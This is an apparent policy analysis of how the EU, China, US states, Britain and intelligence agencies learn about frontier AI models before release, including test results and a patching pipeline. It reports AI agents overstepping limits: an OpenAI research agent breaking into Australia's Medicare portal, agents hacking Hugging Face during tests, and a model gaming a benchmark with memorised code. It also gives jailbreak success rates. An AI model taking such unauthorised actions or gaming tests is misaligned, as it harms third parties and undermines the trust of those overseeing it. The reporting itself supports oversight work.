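The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers report to the European Commission's AI Office.

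Developers must make their first report to the European Commission when they know they are developing one of these models, according to the Commission's guidance for companies. The Act gives them two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they will often know before training starts.

Officials learn from a notification that a large model is coming and who is building it, but not what it will be able to do.

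More detail comes through the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed, though Meta declined in July 2025. Signatories promise to give the AI Office:

- their general safety framework, within five business days of confirming it
- a report on each new model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, by the time the model goes on the EU market
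- a first report on any serious incident, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm

The model report is the most informative of these, but it hardly counts as advance access. A developer can submit it on launch day, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version first. The code also lets developers redact information when national security law requires it. This could affect reports on American models, because the NSA's benchmark is classified and a model's score on it may be too.

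Incident reports can reach governments while a model is still in testing. On 31 July 2026, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately, before the incidents became public, about hacking by their AI models during tests (ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). Such a report can reveal more about a model's abilities than a notification does, but it comes only after something has gone wrong.

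### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the Act has a gap here. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and its duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the commentary, it is debatable whether the duties on documentation, testing and security applied to the models involved.

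However, the duty to notify would make little sense if the Act ignored models in development, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. The most sensible reading is probably that a developer has duties during development if it plans a European release, and few or none otherwise. If so, the Act could miss models that developers use only internally or offer only to American organisations, which are some of the models officials most want to know about.

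### What the Commission has demanded since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

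The AI Office normally asks for documents first. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Act mentions access through the developer's interface and other technical means, including source code. It doesn't mention the weights, so a developer may well resist handing them over.

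The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but that must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on the 26th. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. She said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. She did not name the recipients, but Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, which is plausible.

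The Commission asked how the companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Because these questions are about company procedures, the Commission might learn, for example, that a developer gives outside testers very little time, but it would not learn how well the next model can hack.

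It is also unclear how binding the first requests were. Euractiv reported that companies are legally required to answer, but that a company that ignores a request faces a fine only after the Commission has sent another. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, notes that the August documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq's analysis, information requests are legally binding in general, but for some AI systems the Office supervises, nobody has to answer a simple request, although a misleading answer can bring a fine. A developer could probably have ignored the August letter without an immediate penalty, but few companies would want to start their relationship with a new regulator that way.

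The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation of any model under its new powers, either before or after release. One reason may be that its guidance calls technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the stronger powers for cases where those discussions fail. Staffing may be another reason. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, so it may be preparing to evaluate models under these powers.

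### China's assessment before launch

China checks AI services before they open to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which regulators have interpreted broadly to include ordinary chatbots. The provider has to carry out a security assessment and register the service, and in practice it can't launch until the service is registered.

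The company first assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. It sends the results, along with material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The provincial office checks the file and passes it to the national regulator, which publishes the names of registered services.

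The assessment was designed to find 31 risks listed in a 2024 technical document, which a national standard replaced in November 2025. The list began with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state. The other risks included discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of people's privacy. The provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, had to try at least 1,000 of them, and passed if at least 90% of the answers were acceptable.

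In a separate test of refusals, the model had to decline at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit stopped a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

These scores are very weak evidence of capability. A mediocre chatbot and a model that can hack into a bank could get the same result if both avoid forbidden subjects. The stronger model could even look safer, since it is probably better at following instructions about what not to say. The 2024 document did list longer-term dangers that providers should pay attention to, including AI that deceives people, copies itself, writes malware or helps to make biological weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for them.

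Chinese officials also learn from the assessment which companies are about to launch, roughly what data each model was trained on and how its filters work. They can hold a service back, which is a stronger power than CAISI or UK AISI has under its agreements with developers, but they use it mainly to control content.

The measures exempt organisations from the assessment if they develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company could use a very capable model internally for months without registering it. The assessment also gives Chinese officials no early look at American frontier models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

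### Reports to US states

California's reporting duty is unusual because it covers models that a developer uses only internally. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later retraining.

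Every three months, such a company must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company must consider, among other things, whether a model could get around human oversight.

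California's law is one of very few that regularly give officials information about models before release, and a developer cannot delay the reports by delaying a launch. But a quarterly schedule is slow for this industry. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after first using it internally. If the timing of reports is unrelated to that of models, a report due every 91 days has about a 46% chance of falling within a 42-day gap. California would therefore receive no report during such a gap slightly more than half the time, unless the company reported early.

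The state also depends on the company's own judgement, because it gets only a summary of the assessment and has no access to the model to check it. The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and has no laboratory for testing AI. Its staff can ask for an explanation of an alarming summary, but they would struggle to notice if a summary understated the risks.

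Secrecy is another limit, because outsiders cannot tell whether the summaries contain anything useful. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests and requires the office to restrict them to staff who need to see them. That is sensible, since a summary might describe how a model evaded its developer's controls.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it, which is too late to count as advance access. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let anyone stop a release.

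New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any reports. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's ordinary one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act explicitly applies to developing a model as well as deploying one, according to Huxiu's commentary. The main disclosures under the state laws are still due at deployment, however, and officials see the development stage only indirectly, according to the same commentary, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. The audits are presumably an Illinois requirement, since California's law has none. Because they are yearly, an auditor may see months of work on an unreleased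 model or may arrive just after its launch.

### Britain's access, from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1

Britain has no comparable reporting law for frontier models, but until September 2026 UK AISI's voluntary arrangements gave it a much closer look at them than the EU or California had. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister may have meant Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, but the institute had Mythos Preview by April, when it published its test results for that model.

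There is much less evidence about other foreign governments and Mythos Preview, and it is unclear which of them asked for the model or how many were refused. Some foreign companies obtained versions of Mythos, including the South Korean telecommunications firm in the June dispute, but that does not mean their governments could use the model.

The White House seems to have limited how widely Anthropic could share Mythos Preview. Officials opposed the company's plan to add about 70 users, which would have brought the total to about 120, according to *White House Blocks Anthropic’s Plan To Expand Mythos Access* from the news aggregator Particle.news. They reportedly cited security and a shortage of computing capacity. It is unclear whether the 70 included any foreign government.

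By the summer, developers needed the government's approval more regularly. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that they would now need it for their lists of partners for restricted models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that allied governments would have to guess how the process worked because the August framework was unpublished.

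Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and UK AISI was not among them. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report. Anthropic said only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

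One British government source feared that the institute would stop getting the most advanced models, and some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold this one, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the same report. They had no confirmation at that stage. The Cabinet Office was more positive in public, pointing out that UK AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

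### The request that the US go first

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the report to one person familiar with the matter and one senior American official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official then confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose article appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The existence of a request is therefore fairly well established, though nobody appears to have published its text.

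The senior American official said the US wanted to review the models and secure its own systems before partners received them. The official explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Most of the others said little:

- The White House did not immediately respond to requests for comment.
- Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, and did not immediately answer Bloomberg.
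- OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.
- The British government said that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with both companies. Officials played down the effect.

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. He wrote that it could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", such as Astra, through its relationships with developers. Missing a minor update does matter less than missing a new generation, but UK AISI's own tests of two versions of Mythos Preview had shown how much a later version can change the results.

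It is unclear whether this was a long-standing policy. UK AISI had tested several American models before release, including Astra only weeks earlier, but the US may have tested each of them first, as the official's claim would imply. Senior British officials were apparently surprised in September, so any earlier policy was either informal or had not caused a noticeable delay.

It is also unclear how large the effect is. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted two cases in a month where Anthropic declined to submit a model. Other accounts name only Mythos 5.1, so Kelly may have counted the same model twice. No report names an OpenAI model that UK AISI missed because of the request.

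The stated reason is partly convincing, since early access gives officials time to repair their own systems. But a test in a British government laboratory is much less risky than a commercial release. The official could have given a more specific reason for caution but didn't mention the institute's July incident, in which models acted against real organisations during its tests.

Britain could lose most of its advance access if it had to go after the United States. If UK AISI had to wait the full 30 days that Trump's order allows American officials, and the developer then released the model to everyone, the institute would get no time with it before the public did. It would still have some time if the developer released the model to selected partners first. The developer and the public would also lose an independent second opinion like the one UK AISI gave on Astra.

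### The October reversal

The US changed its position within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request and that developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had worked with the US to keep the institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Telegraph credited the US reversal to his lobbying.

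Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

His statement is the latest clear account of the policy, but it leaves open whether British testers now get a model at the same time as the Americans or still wait for them to finish. UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, which suggests its access has continued, although publication does not show when the testing began. Outsiders will find it difficult to track access model by model. In January, when an MP asked which recent models the institute had received before release, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial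 Intelligence* that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing.

Some researchers think Britain should seek firmer guarantees of access than commercial contracts. A University of Surrey press release on a paper about the June cut-off of foreign users recommends agreements between governments instead, and also recommends adding the loss of access to frontier AI to national risk registers. Minval Politika reported that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of that risk in August.

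An agreement between governments would address the problem in September, when the White House objected and Anthropic apparently complied. It would not give Britain power over the developers, and the US could still break it. But if the agreement were published, a withdrawal would be visible, and the US would have to explain it to an ally.

A British law requiring early access would have the opposite weakness. It could bind a company that wanted to sell in Britain, but the British and American governments might then give that company contradictory instructions. A developer with its staff, computers and largest customers in the United States would probably follow the American ones. The Commission could face the same problem if it demanded access to an American model that the White House wanted to keep in the United States.

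### The routes compared

The American federal arrangements appear in the first row for comparison.

| Jurisdiction | Route | Timing | Depth of access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary agreements and the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days before release to partners under the order; no published minimum | Use of the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed | None under the agreements or the order's review; export controls used once |
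| European Union | AI Act and code of practice | Notice during development; model report at launch or up to 15 business days later | Documents so far; legal power to get access to a model | Fines, required safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| China | Security assessment and registration | Before a service opens to the mainland public | Documents and content tests | Can hold back or suspend a service |
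| California | SB 53 | Every three months for internal use, or on another agreed schedule; incidents within 15 days | Developer's own summary | Fines, but no power to stop a release |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents within 72 hours | Reports | Fines |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Mostly at deployment, with yearly audits | Disclosures and outside audits | Unclear whether officials could delay a release |
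| Britain | Voluntary testing by UK AISI | Before release for many models, but not Mythos 5.1 | Use of the model, sometimes with safeguards removed | None over a release |

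## What do governments learn through intelligence and informal channels?

American officials cannot ask DeepSeek or Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, for an early copy of a model. They learn about Chinese AI from published material, the movement of computer chips, espionage, and tests of models that anyone can download. They can ask American developers directly, but the law limits what they may find out about those companies in secret. Very little of this is public. The main exception is the testing of Chinese models, for which CAISI has published several results.

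### Four ways to watch a foreign developer

Governments can learn a good deal from open sources. Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so analysts can find its revenue in its accounts. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. The announcement gave every government two weeks' notice of the weights without an agreement or espionage. Open sources are limited, however, because developers choose what to announce.

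Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which are harder to hide than a company's plans. Officials who can track those chips and the data centres that house them can estimate how large a model the company could train. House investigators claimed in 2025 that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of them under export restrictions (The Washington Times, 2025). More recently, Zhipu allegedly postponed releases because it lost access to chips after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A chip count gives only a rough upper limit on model size, and American export records do not cover the Huawei chips that DeepSeek is moving to.

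A developer can also get more out of its chips through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model and used advanced chips in Thailand. His claim may be based on intelligence, but the dates are a reason to want to see the evidence. Fable 5 had been on public sale for fewer than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That is enough time to collect outputs for a late stage of training, but not much more.

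Human sources and intercepted messages could give a government advance access in the full sense by revealing what the other methods miss, such as the internal test scores of an unreleased model, a failed training run, or a plan to give a model to the army before the public. It is not publicly known whether any Western agency has such sources inside a Chinese developer. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees had received classified briefings for the report, which has a classified annex. The agencies evidently have some information to give Congress, but outsiders cannot judge its sources or quality.

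Because of this secrecy, some people in Washington suspect that China has an advantage that published tests do not capture, and only espionage could settle the matter. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that anxiety takes the place of evidence, and that people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. She may be right about many of the claims she examines, but tests of released models cannot rule out a much stronger unreleased one. Overestimating or underestimating a rival could also make conflict more likely.

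Directly testing a downloaded model is the most reliable of the four methods, but it usually starts after release, so it is not advance access. It shows officials what attackers can already get and gives them a baseline for guessing what comes next.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published at least six assessments of Chinese models:

| Model | Published | What CAISI tested | Main result |
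|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 17 September 2026 | Cyber | Most cyber-capable open-weight model to date |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | 41 exploit tasks and ten runs on a simulated network | Well below the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, hijacking and safeguards | Cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February |
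| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 12 December 2025 | Eight benchmarks and political censorship | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Several DeepSeek models | 30 September 2025 | Safeguards and political narratives, among others | Far easier to jailbreak than American models |

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Because the model's weights are open, Japan needed nobody's permission to test it, which is an advantage for governments without agreements of their own. However, the private evaluator Irregular found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined (Pogorelec,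 *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). A model that remembers a published exploit is still useful to a criminal, but its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle a flaw nobody has seen.

The Kimi K3 test was the fastest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's planned deadline for releasing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

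On The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished one of its ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 2% and 40% (calculated with the same Wilson interval as the British results).

Of these reports, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detail about its method. Staff described downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on CAISI's own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the test questions or quietly supply a different version. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It tested the American models with their outer filters switched off.

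The gap was largest in hacking and long software tasks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. (The Kimi K3 report gives GLM-5.2 24%, so scores can differ by this much between two official tests within a month.) The gap was much smaller on one set of competition mathematics problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but did not refuse any of ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit.

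In earlier reports, CAISI also examined models' politics and found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. In its 2025 report on DeepSeek, NIST found that the company's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models.

### How many months behind?

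Officials and journalists often reduce these results to a number of months. The calculation in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* borrows from the statistics of school exams. CAISI (2026) treats each model *i* as a student with ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* as a question with difficulty *δⱼ*. The chance of success is

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities from all the results at once and puts them on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

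DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of the tests private. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI showed a widening gap, while an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. CAISI also still had to decide which fields should count. It gave five fields equal weight, though it had only one benchmark for cyber and estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a sample of the tasks.

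The gap in cyber capabilities seems to have narrowed by the summer. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In November, the House committees said that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware reported at about the same time that Chinese models might fall nine months behind. Both could be right, since the committees were referring to hacking and Tom's Hardware to models in general. Comparing release dates also ignores how long each developer held its model before releasing it.

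Slow publication reduces the value of the tests. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and released its findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) wants public risk assessments within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. CAISI has taken much longer than that, and three days would leave little time to correct a faulty test. A short warning within 72 hours and a full report a few weeks later would be more realistic.

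### What are American agencies told to collect?

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI made rivals' operations against the American AI industry a top-tier intelligence priority and directed agencies to warn developers promptly about spies and hackers. It therefore focused mainly on the theft of American models, and less on what foreign developers could build themselves.

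Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and White House staff work together to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It also recommends assessing rivals' models and how widely people use them.

The plan still guided policy in May 2026, when NIST cited it as a basis for CAISI's renegotiated agreements. But it only makes recommendations, and the intelligence agencies' actual priorities are classified. The status of Biden's memorandum is less clear. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it and ordered a review of actions taken under that order, but he did not revoke the memorandum by name. His own memorandum of June 2026 deals with many of the same agencies and may have replaced it. Even if it didn't, agencies would follow Trump's priorities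 where the two memorandums conflict.

### Briefings, cleared staff and company reports

The simplest informal channel between a government and its domestic AI companies is conversation. In a briefing, a company can tell officials about things that no evaluator has thought to test, such as a training run planned for next year. VandeHei's account of companies warning the NSA about their progress on encryption, if accurate, is one example.

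The channel is fast but has few checks. In June, the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 a day after Amazon's warning, before anyone could establish how serious the flaw was.

Some company staff hold security clearances, so they can hear classified information and explain whether a threat is technically realistic. Companies and governments can also have close personal ties. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time reserve officers, including one each from OpenAI and Meta. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, has sat on OpenAI's board since 2024. Such people can help companies and governments understand each other, but they have obligations to both.

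Secondments, in which an employee works temporarily for the other side, are a more formal arrangement that raises the same problem. The Defense Department can exchange staff with companies, but the law bars company employees on these assignments from seeing trade secrets that would be valuable to their employer. In June, Anthropic promised to supply staff to work alongside government evaluators, which is close to a secondment. Neither the agencies nor the developers appear to publish how many people move between them or what information those people may take back.

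Developers also publish threat reports on how criminals and foreign states misuse their models. The developers' own records show misuse that an intelligence agency usually cannot see. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations.

Reports about competitors need more caution. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the Chinese model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In the foreword of the House report, the committees repeated the paper's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview but attributed it only to "an American frontier AI developer", so readers would not learn from the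 foreword that the developer sells a rival product. The finding may well be right, since CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber, but it should not count as independent government intelligence.

### Why can't the NSA just look?

The NSA could not lawfully break into OpenAI's network to see its next model, because American law protects companies as well as citizens. A firm incorporated in the United States normally counts as a "US person". Executive Order 12333, which has set the basic rules for the intelligence agencies since 1981, forbids them to collect foreign intelligence inside the country in order to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. To wiretap a US person for intelligence purposes, the government generally needs a court order and probable cause to believe the target is working for a foreign power.

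The protection has gaps. Agencies may use public information and anything a company shares voluntarily, which is one reason the voluntary agreements matter so much to them. An agency watching a Chinese developer may also pick up that developer's messages to an American firm, although it must follow rules on keeping and sharing them. The FBI can investigate a suspected foreign spy inside an AI company. Officials have claimed no power to spy on domestic developers just to learn what their models can do, and there is no public evidence of a secret programme.

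These protections matter less to other governments. OpenAI is a foreign company to Australia, for example. But Australia depends heavily on American intelligence and is unlikely to risk that relationship by spying on an American firm, so in practice it has to wait for OpenAI to share information.

### How Australia found out about a break-in

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It read some internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted the deputy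 prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

Emails tabled in the Australian parliament show how the government learned of the break-in, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in by Australian dates (84 from the Californian date). The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. It took nine days for the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute to hear about the break-in.

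It took 92 days for the prime minister's office to learn of the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not documented it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and the Australian government took the last nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's slowness but also wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he accepted that this was a mistake and that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than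 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Under California's 15-day limit, counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, it would have had to report almost four weeks earlier than it did. Neither limit would have made OpenAI notice the break-in sooner or made Services Australia pass the warning on.

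A US federal task force reportedly plans a protocol for reporting such breaches, but no text, deadline or starting date appears to be public. To prevent a repeat of the Australian case, the protocol would need to name a contact available at any hour to read reports, and require developers to search their records for incidents regularly. It would also have to cover foreign victims, because if developers reported only to an American agency, Australia would depend on the US government to pass the warning on.

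## How is early knowledge used for defence and contingency planning?

The most direct use of early knowledge is to repair software before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic has published figures on this work with Mythos Preview, while the US government has mostly published plans and deadlines. Governments have done much less to prepare for emergencies that the repairs fail to prevent.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

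Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free software library, to encrypt connections and check that a website is genuine. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge a website's proof of identity, so a fake bank site would have looked legitimate to a customer. Anthropic says the flaw now has a patch.

For most such findings, Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces the flaw and reassesses how serious it is. They check that nobody has already fixed it, then send a detailed report to the code's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write and release a patch, which every user then has to install. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

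The maintainers therefore usually hear about a flaw first, and officials may not hear about it before publication. The 90-day convention is also three times as long as the government's maximum access period under Executive Order 14409. A flaw that an official found on the first day of access could easily still be unpatched when the trusted partners received the model.

Releasing a patch creates a new danger for anyone slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Hackers can now use AI to build an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

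### What the Mythos Preview partners found and fixed

By 22 May 2026, about 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic did not publish what share of the flaws the partners found had been fixed.

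It gave more detail on its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 serious flaws had not gone through the checks because maintainers asked to see them immediately. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530. Counting flaws of every severity, they had patched 97 out of 1,596, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

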